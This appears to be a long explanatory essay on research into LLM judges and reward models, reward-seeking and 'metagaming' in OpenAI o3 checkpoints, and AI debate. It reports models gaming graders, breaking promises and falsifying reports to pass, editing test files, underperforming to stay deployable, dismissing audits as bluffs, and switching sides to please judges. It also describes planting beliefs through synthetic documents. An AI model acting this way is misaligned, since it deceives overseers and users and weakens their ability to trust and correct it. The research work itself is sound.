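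AI judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli estimates that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

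Kohli's averages imply that when one model was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair about 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors had been independent. That is above the halfway mark in the example, although with three options, two wrong models could still give different answers. Hard questions explain only a small part of the overlap. The models also tended to label pairs as contradictions too readily, which accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the 51 pairs that all of them got wrong.

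Choosing judges from different companies helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them. But the paper's ten judges were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. High agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are accurate. Gehrmann had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 decide whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The two models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but a metric trained specifically for the task matched the human verdicts better than either model did.

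These studies used fixed sets of questions, which probably makes a second judge look more useful than it is after training. If a policy learns to exploit a weakness that many judges share, most of its outputs may end up exploiting it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that judges of different families and sizes share a blind spot for wrong answers in mathematics. Training a policy against several judges at once removes the tricks that fool only one of them but still rewards those that fool them all, so the judges' agreement about the finished policy is poor evidence of its quality. GPT-4.1 failed as a second judge of the Llama policy, though a judge from another company would have been a harder test, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge. People found the trick only by reading the outputs.

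### When the policy supplies the comparisons

The judges in that experiment were trained on other models' answers and then stayed fixed, so the policy could find their errors. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is often trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that the reward model can then learn to prefer the policy's habits. They call this *alignment tampering*, though it can happen without the policy planning it or being aware that it is in training.

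Researchers built a policy that paired good answers with an irrelevant habit of mentioning "AI". When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy was meant to give, with equal probability, either a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a bad answer that didn't mention it. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four became a training pair for the reward model. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When 20 people did the ranking for about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

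Every one of those preferences could be correct, since the answers that mentioned AI really were better. But when two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. The comparisons recorded only which answer won, so they couldn't show the reward model that the keyword wasn't the reason. The reward model wrongly learned to treat the keyword itself as making an answer better, and in similar matched pairs it preferred the answer with the keyword 76.9% of the time.

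Training against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-n sampling with 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. When Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with nine more troubling habits, including sexist propaganda, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and arguments for the AI system's self-preservation, all nine became more common.

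A fixed judge can't absorb a habit in this way, but the habit can still spread. Mentions of AI spread under best-of-n sampling with four public reward models as judges, although these models had learned nothing from the policy and preferred answers that didn't mention AI in 70% to 87% of matched pairs. This happened because the policy's only good answers were the ones that mentioned AI. The reward models would presumably have preferred a good answer that didn't mention AI if the policy had written one.

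The difference between the judges is clearer with policies that had no such link between habit and quality. Under one of the fixed reward models, choosing from 16 answers instead of 4 reduced mentions of AI from 15.6% to 13.4% in Qwen3 4B and from 17.6% to 14.8% in Llama 3.2 3B. Reinforcement learning against reward models trained on the tampered comparisons increased mentions, from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%. With a fixed judge, the policy moves towards the judge's errors, but here the policy's habit first changed the judge, which could then pass the habit on to other policies.

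Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between habit and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such a link arises in normal training. Even when the link was weak, with keyword answers only slightly better than the others, best-of-n sampling raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share didn't rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good. An ordinary dataset with 5% tampered pairs mixed in produced a comparable effect.

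Existing remedies reduced the habit of mentioning AI only when they also reduced quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held mentions of AI to 59% and 67%, but policies trained with them beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for a third design that let the habit reach 100%. Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy and retraining the reward model did little for the first few rounds. By the fifth round, the habit was spreading much more slowly, but quality was also improving much more slowly. By then both answers mentioned AI in 64.52% of the pairs, up from 3.12% at the start, and the reward model can't learn to favour the habit from a pair in which both answers have it.

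## OpenAI training checkpoints that follow what they believe the grader wants

The policies that fooled AI judges could have done so without any belief about who was scoring them. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acts on such beliefs. They used four *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. All four came from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at making o3 more capable, before any safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

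### The same behaviour for two reasons

A reward-seeker behaves like a model that serves its developers until the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar, earlier case, in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, a difference that shows only when the coin is moved.

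The usual remedy for the coin problem is to train on more varied levels, so that running right no longer earns the reward. This may not work on a reward-seeker. If it correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each new situation, it still gets full reward, so training won't penalise it.

One could instead read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the earliest and latest o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of a grader. Even when a model does discuss its grader, the reasoning is often too long and wandering to explain the final choice.

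Another simple method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one demonstration, a user asked the late checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But a prompt that openly states a conflict between the grader and the user also looks like a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, recognised such a prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style the user wanted.

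Højmark and colleagues tested the prompt method extensively. When they instructed a model to serve one party above all others, the method correctly identified that party, with differences in behaviour of around 90 percentage points. But it showed no increase in reward-seeking between the early and late o3 checkpoints, and on many comparisons it showed a decline. The researchers concluded that the method can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints by it. They had some independent evidence for this, because the late checkpoint also followed ordinary instructions in prompts less reliably. But they also doubted the method because its results contradicted the increase they expected, so the case for an increase depends on how well their other method works.

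### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

The other method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, changes a model's beliefs before the test begins. It continues the model's training on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as though some claim were true. The model then tends to treat the claim as true, so the test prompt doesn't have to mention it.

The claims concerned points of Python style that have no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop, put text in single or double quotes, and write code that handles errors gracefully or stops at the first error. One invented document was the transcript of a staff meeting at which OpenAI's leadership demanded double quotes. Another was a script for a training video in which graders rewarded comprehensions. The documents described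 what somebody wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, so that the model being trained could not simply copy the behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues began by instilling one preference at a time, but the results didn't show whose preferences the model was following. They took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. A model that serves users could likewise learn that graders reward comprehensions, infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

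The researchers solved this by giving a second party the opposite preference and training another copy of the model with the two preferences swapped. They call this a *contrastive belief update*.

| | First copy believes | Second copy believes |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards | comprehensions | loops |
| Users prefer | loops | comprehensions |

A model that serves the grader writes more comprehensions in the first copy than in the second. One that serves users writes more in the second, and one that serves neither writes about the same number in both. A general tendency to write comprehensions affects both copies, so it cancels out of the comparison, as does any effect of the documents merely mentioning comprehensions.

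The comparison uses log-odds. If R is the share of programs that contain comprehensions, its log-odds are ln(R / (1 − R)), and

gap = log-odds of R in the first copy − log-odds of R in the second copy.

A positive gap is in the grader's favour. If the shares are 80% and 40%, the difference is 40 points and the log-odds gap is 1.8. A model that nearly always writes comprehensions might instead have shares of 99% and 95%. That difference is only 4 points, because the share had almost no room to rise, but the log-odds gap is 1.7. The log-odds gap can therefore be used to compare habits that start from very different levels. A share of exactly 0% or 100% would make the log-odds infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary program of each kind to the count.

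Each copy trained on two sets of documents. Each set contained 4,600 texts, and the sets were matched in total length. Besides the grader, the parties were users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and the EU. The EU served as a control, since there is little reason for a made-up European law on loops to affect a model's behavior.

### Models with a known target

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models they already knew would favor a particular party. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make the training data for each copy, they told the original model to act for the chosen party in situations where the three parties wanted different things, kept the attempts that did so, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be the model's own aim. In new conflicts,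 the three trained models favored their target party 67%, 72% and 70% of the time, respectively.

On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each of the three models was trained to please. For the model trained to please graders, swapping the grader's and user's preferences changed the share of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. Across four kinds of coding test, the method also identified the correct target for the models trained to please graders and leadership. It did worse with the model trained to please users, whose average gap slightly favored the grader in three of the four.

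The researchers blame the model more than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. When asked directly, it named users as its target 82% of the time, while the other two named theirs 94% and 99%. It still favoured users more than the original did, so the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for judging whom a single model is trying to please. One set of documents might also be more believable than another, which could bias the result for a single model but shouldn't affect a comparison between versions that read the same documents.

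A further test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding code that passed its tests by any means. Both models had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues averaged the shift in comprehensions towards the grader over the three parties they set against it. This average rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed stronger reward hacking than Kimi did.

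The result is informative because the documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had only learned a habit of editing test files would have no reason to change the loops it writes when its beliefs about the grader changed. Training on one kind of cheating apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader's wishes in general. Unlike a high score alone, this is evidence that it explicitly models the grader.

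### The grader's growing pull on o3

For each of the four o3 checkpoints, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether it was measured against users, leadership or the EU. The estimated probability that it grew was 1.000 in all three cases. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

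The gap between grader and users clearly grew on the short exercises, but it more likely shrank than grew on coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma. These results all come from one training run of one model.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of points of style. In one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy, these preferences were swapped. The model faced a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

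| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty led it to keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint became more honest under both sets of beliefs, probably because all the documents discussed honesty and promises.

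In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It raised the option of admitting that it couldn't finish, wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?", and concluded that the unit tests would fail. It then made the promise and broke it. The same difference between early and late checkpoints appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

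The honesty documents described situations similar to the promise test, which may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. But both checkpoints received the same documents, so the similarity doesn't easily explain why the effect was so much larger in the late one.

### Other explanations for the increase

The late checkpoint might just be better at remembering the documents. All four checkpoints knew the preferences about equally well when questioned directly, but the late one mentioned them more often during coding tasks. The researchers therefore repeated the style analysis using only transcripts in which the model correctly recalled a preference and got none wrong. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each of the grader's three opponents. However, this check used little data from the early checkpoint, keeping at most 1.1% of its transcripts on each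 of the ten tests added for o3.

The same recall data make it less certain that the model was choosing its grader over its developers. In the four tests where the researchers counted, the checkpoints' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and hardly ever mentioned what users or leadership wanted. In many cases, then, the model may have thought of the grader's wishes without weighing them against the developers'. Højmark and colleagues also found that the models with known targets tended to recall their own target's preferences best. Selective recall may therefore be part of what makes a model reward-seeking. It is still a weaker finding than a deliberate choice against the developers, and the promise transcript is clearer evidence of such a choice.

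Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also appears among transcripts of similar length. When the researchers asked, the late checkpoint didn't rate the documents about graders as more realistic than the others. Another possible explanation, which they have not tested, is that an experienced programmer connects questions of style with graders more readily than with executives. They suggest testing this by making the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, which would be just as closely connected with code.

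A model might also notice that somebody had planted its beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 transcripts for such doubts and found one, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about grading was "a red herring". This is reassuring about these models, but the search could find only doubts that a model wrote down.

### Reasoning about oversight before and after safety training

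The reasoning o3 wrote during this same stage of training had already attracted attention. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about scoring or monitoring that isn't part of the situation described to it. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. In one of the paper's examples, a model working on a programming task reasons about whether hidden tests will detect how it got around a requirement.

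Such reasoning, or metagaming, became more common during capabilities training, in tests of both alignment and ability. In alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model writes that it seems to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In one test involving logs, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

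How much the model reasoned about the evaluation also depended on its incentives. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would stop OpenAI from deploying it, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. There was no such increase in a second version, where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

Metagaming is a looser category than reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. o3's reasoning about oversight grew, but its rate of bad behaviour in several tests ended about where it had begun. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues wanted a measure based on behaviour.

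Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the last of these checkpoints with the version of o3 that OpenAI deployed after safety training. The effect varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Model may falsify a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Model faces an impossible programming task and may claim success | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
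| Model may underperform so that it stays deployable | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success in the first row could mean that the model learned to be honest about the logs, or that it learned to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Training directly against reasoning about oversight would make the problem worse if it taught models to hide that reasoning. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a ChatGPT sample.

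*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a smaller test of the same models. A prompt asks for one kind of number, but a line of code-like text hints that another kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It didn't do so when the field was labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any conspicuous hint. It still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned. It even worked out hints written in an obscure, hard-to-read programming language.

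Warnings about checks had a limited effect. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told that an audit was almost certain. When told that a person would read its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff because there would be too much to read. In the finance model, checking more answers always weakens the incentive to match the judge, but those checks change the reward itself, whereas a policy may not believe a warning about audits.

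### Grader awareness that stays unspoken

Anthropic has looked for grader awareness in the internal activity of its Claude models, which can reveal thoughts missing from their written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a technical report published with the model, describes a monitor that reads this activity during reinforcement learning. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

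Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's internal activity distinguished training tasks that were easy to exploit from those that were harder to exploit. This distinction grew sharper over training, and unspoken reasoning about graders also increased. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was evidently helping it to score.

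*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 work, cautions that these results concern awareness of graders and don't directly measure reward-seeking. A model could use what it knows about the grader to understand what the task requires, and in that case suppressing the knowledge would also lower its score. The Claude results do suggest that the written record understates how often models take graders into account, and that this isn't unique to OpenAI's training.

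METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The o3 checkpoints showed a similar interest in graders. But an investigation after the event can't establish how far that interest determined what the agents did, whereas an experiment that changes the agents' beliefs in a controlled way can.

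### Disputes over what the transcripts mean

Critics of this research doubt that anyone can draw the line that defines metagaming. A model receives only text, and to make sense of a request it has to consider who might have written it and what they would count as a good answer. Two people may set a programming task in the same words, though one wants the model to ignore the grading and the other wants it to think about how the tests work. To tell which person it is dealing with, the model has to think about who wrote the task, and that may already count as metagaming.

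In one cited transcript, the late checkpoint had to decide whether a passage was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The passage was a benchmark question, and the model tried at length to remember which dataset it came from and what the dataset's creators would consider correct. A careful person might well do the same with such an ambiguous question.

The objection has some force against counts of metagaming, which depend on a monitor's judgement of what lies outside the situation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that the reasoning is harmless in itself, and they offered that transcript as an example of reasoning too tangled to interpret. Other cases are clearer, such as a model that decides to respect a rule because someone might be watching. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the contrastive experiments, because they don't require anyone to classify the model's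 thoughts. Even if thinking about graders is harmless, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief about the grader and 9% of the time under the other.

Another objection is that people find these models useful for long conversations about software that nobody grades. If the models tried to satisfy a grader in everything they did, they would waste users' time looking for scoring rules that don't exist. On this view, the models pursue reward mainly in situations that look like a test, and the behavior users notice elsewhere is mostly leftover habit. For example, a model may keep using a stock phrase after the user has asked it to stop, whereas a model pursuing the user's approval would drop it.

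Højmark and colleagues would accept much of this, since they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation and make no claims beyond the tasks they tested. The disagreement is about how much ordinary use resembles a test. Some users report that models regularly cheat on long, unsupervised programming jobs, which are much like training because they have automatic checks and explicit goals.

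The cause of the behaviour is also disputed. Psychologists have long known that people in experiments guess what the researcher hopes to find and act on that guess. A language model has read a great deal about how companies train and test AI, so it may guess in the same way, and reinforcement learning will strengthen the guessing if it earns reward. This could happen without the model wanting reward or having a hidden plan. If this explanation is right, reasoning about the grader should fade where nothing suggests a test, whereas a model that seeks reward to protect some further goal might continue it everywhere. The o3 experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, because the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

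In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argues that a model with a long-term plan would not give itself away by following such an obvious hint, so the late checkpoint was probably pursuing only the immediate reward. The reply is that the model would have risked very little, because developers don't start an expensive retraining when a model follows a hint about numbers, and the model had not yet been through any training that punished it for appearing misaligned. The model's reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because it contains so many layers of guessing about what the testers might want the model to think that it supports almost any reading.

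The two sides also disagree about why the released o3 followed the hint less often. The commenter thinks this was probably because of safety training, and mostly for the right reasons, since OpenAI probably didn't train on prompts like these. The other side replies that o3 still cheats in real use, and that when it doesn't follow the hint, it often writes at length that it must be in an alignment test. If that belief restrains it, safety training has partly taught o3 to expect a different grader.

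## Debaters who know who is judging

The o3 checkpoints had a grader but no opponent to contradict them. Debate adds an opponent, which makes it risky to tell the judge what they want to hear. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models that know more than the people judging them.

### Why the truth should win

In a zero-sum debate, two copies of a model see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner, for instance by judging which one gave the most useful true information.

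In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of either fact but can assess each one after a debater raises it. The debaters follow a single line of argument and skip any point that neither of them expects to change the verdict, so a debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

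A similar debate could settle how many prime numbers there are below a million, even if the judge could not count them. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can use debate to settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

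For human judges, the argument rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar can expect to lose, and in equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the premise holds in a particular setting. It holds in the prime-number debate because the judge makes no mistake at the last step. But if a person believes something false so firmly that no reply will change their mind, the lie is easier to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, taking majority votes, or avoiding questions that people judge badly.

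If trained debaters are nearly always honest, the judge has good reason to trust whoever answers first and suspect the challenger, so a first debater who realises this can lie safely. One remedy is for the judge to favour a debater who justifies their statements over one who won't. Training could also fail to settle at the honest equilibrium. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who become honest and then, for lack of practice, forget how to expose lies. When one of them starts lying again, it wins for a while.

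Later theory has strengthened the guarantee, but it still depends on the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a procedure in which debaters trained to win end up honest on all but a small fraction of questions. An honest debater can always find a flawed step to show the judge, but the judge still has to recognise the flaw. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore requires a safety argument for debate to show that debate is robust to such errors. Irving has also written that systematic human bias can break the argument even before the training of debaters is considered.

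### A question the judge gets wrong

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat the choice of answer as a separate game in which the debaters can predict how an argument between any two answers would end. They call a debate *truth promoting* if the best play always leads to a true answer.

Suppose that on most questions a debater with the true answer beats one with a false answer 80% of the time. But when the question is the capital of Australia, the judge is so sure of Sydney that a debater arguing for Canberra beats one arguing for Sydney only 30% of the time, even after a full debate. If both debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time.

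| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Alice's chance of winning, most questions | Alice's chance of winning, capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 50% | 50% |
| true | false | 80% | 30% |
| false | true | 20% | 70% |
| false | false | 50% | 50% |

On most questions, Alice does better with the true answer whatever Bob says, but when the question is the capital of Australia, she does better with Sydney. She wins 70% of the time instead of 50% if Bob names Canberra, and 50% instead of 30% if he names Sydney. Bob is in the same position, so both say Sydney and the judge never hears the case for Canberra. They would both still say Sydney if Canberra won 49% of the time against it, because each does better with whichever answer is more likely to win.

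Developers could prevent this by assigning the debaters opposite sides. On a test of 100 questions, ten of them like the Australian one, the judge would then be right on 72 of the 90 easier questions and 3 of the other ten, for a total of 75. Debaters who choose their own answers would give 90 true answers, but they would be wrong on all ten questions where the debate doesn't correct the judge's mistake.

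Debaters who know which ten of the 100 questions the judge gets wrong can win by giving false answers to those ten, which makes them less accurate. If they know only that the judge gets one question in ten wrong, their best policy is to tell the truth on all 100, because the true answer wins 75% of the time on average.

Kovařík and Carey also study debates about numbers, in which the first debater's payoff is

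|judge's final belief − a₂| − |judge's final belief − a₁|,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two debaters' answers. However the argument goes, a debater does best to have named the number that the judge ends up believing. This is close to the finance model's payoff at r = 1, with an added reward for the opponent's miss. Their judge reasons perfectly but can take in only a limited number of facts, so even a judge without any bias may settle on a wrong number.

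In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, successful lies were concentrated where the judge was weak. The judge was a small network that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They chose each pixel by trying thousands of continuations on the judge, so they knew how it would react. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the judge was easily persuaded that a 5 was an 8, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels and so couldn't point to the gaps that rule out an 8. A debater free to choose its answer would have done better to lie on the 11% of images where the liar won.

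The liar also had to name the false digit in advance. Without this rule, the liar could keep changing its claim to fit the pixels already revealed, and the honest player won only 74.4% of the time.

### Choosing the judge's side

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether language models use information about a judge when they choose what to argue. They first measured what each model believed, because a debater who argues for a false answer isn't lying if it thinks the answer is true. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student who needs to pass. They asked each question several times, then reworded it and asked again. They kept the 145 on which no model changed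 its answer with the wording.

Each model then chose a side to defend, in either a debate or a consultancy. The prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own answer, and instructed the model to convince that judge and win. In one case, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge who leaned towards vigilante justice.

The models rarely defended a side they had earlier rejected when the prompt didn't describe the judge. When it did, all four frequently switched to the side the judge would favour, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 in each). The prospect of an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would contradict them, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

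To switch in this way, a model needs a second-order belief, or its equivalent, drawn from the description of the judge. However, the prompt included that description and an instruction to win, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would look for such clues unasked. Carro and colleagues also didn't train the models to debate or test judges who agreed with the model. Since the questions had no right answer, switching sides couldn't make the models less accurate.

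### Belief and persuasion

The models then argued their cases in three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged them. All four debaters and the consultants won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The models' choices also seem unwise, because they gave up the side they argued best to suit the judge.

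But the debaters had prepared for a different judge. Their prompts told them to expect someone vindictive, for example, while the researchers gave Haiku no persona and told it to be analytical and objective. The experiment therefore can't show whether switching sides would have helped the debaters win with a judge who really held the views described.

Haiku also seems to have favored particular sides. Across repeated contests on the same question, it picked the same side 78% of the time in consultancy and about 85% of the time in debate, where 50% is the lowest possible figure. If Haiku tended to share the debaters' views, they would have won more often when arguing for the side they believed in simply because the judge already agreed. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that AI judges give higher scores to arguments that match the beliefs they acquired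 in training, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. Carro and colleagues didn't measure Haiku's beliefs beforehand, so they can't separate the effect of the debater's conviction from that of the judge's agreement.

Another result from Carro and colleagues makes it look more likely that the judge was simply agreeing with a debater than that the arguments convinced it. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, and it rated the ones that went against that model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may lead to more elaborate text, as lying can in people, though they are unsure how far the comparison applies to AI systems. Despite the higher ratings, the sides with the better-rated arguments won less often.

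### Jargon, padding and fallacies

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Brown University in which two AI debaters argued over who was guilty in one of four detective stories. One accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each debater set the scene, made its case and replied to its opponent. The debaters could interpret the story's facts differently but were not allowed to invent any. The judges were 369 people who each read one debate, without the original story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit.

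The researchers rewrote one side's case and reply in a style meant to exploit a human bias, and left the other side's words unchanged. They tried four styles:

- anchoring, which plays on people's tendency to hold on to what they heard first
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that sounds professional but adds nothing
- verbosity, or making the argument longer

For each story and style, they rewrote what the culprit's accuser said in two debates and what the innocent suspect's accuser said in two others. That gave 64 rewritten debates, plus four originals.

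| Style | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The interval for each single style includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that any one of them works. Taken together, the styles do shift verdicts. If the judges would otherwise split evenly, a debater who used one of these styles would win about 59% of the time against an opponent who didn't.

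That is a large effect compared with the advantage of being right. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second, an average of only 52%. If only the liar used a biased style, the truth would win less than half the time, and the payoff table would favour lying. But the styles helped whichever side used them, much like the persuasive features in the finance model, so an honest debater has just as much reason to adopt them. If both sides used them and the effects cancelled out, the truth would keep its small advantage. The researchers didn't test this, because they never gave a style to both sides at once.

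The figures for speaking order suggest that people favour whoever speaks first, but this evidence is weak. The order was fixed within each story, and the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. Haiku, in contrast, favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of Carro and colleagues' models when the debaters took turns. A debater might therefore want to know whether a person or an AI system is judging before deciding when to speak. Irving and colleagues had proposed removing any such advantage by having debaters speak at the same time or by holding each debate twice with the order reversed.

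Judges who noticed the biased style seem to have resisted it better. The 88 people who correctly identified which side used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But judges answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to find fault with a side they have already rejected.

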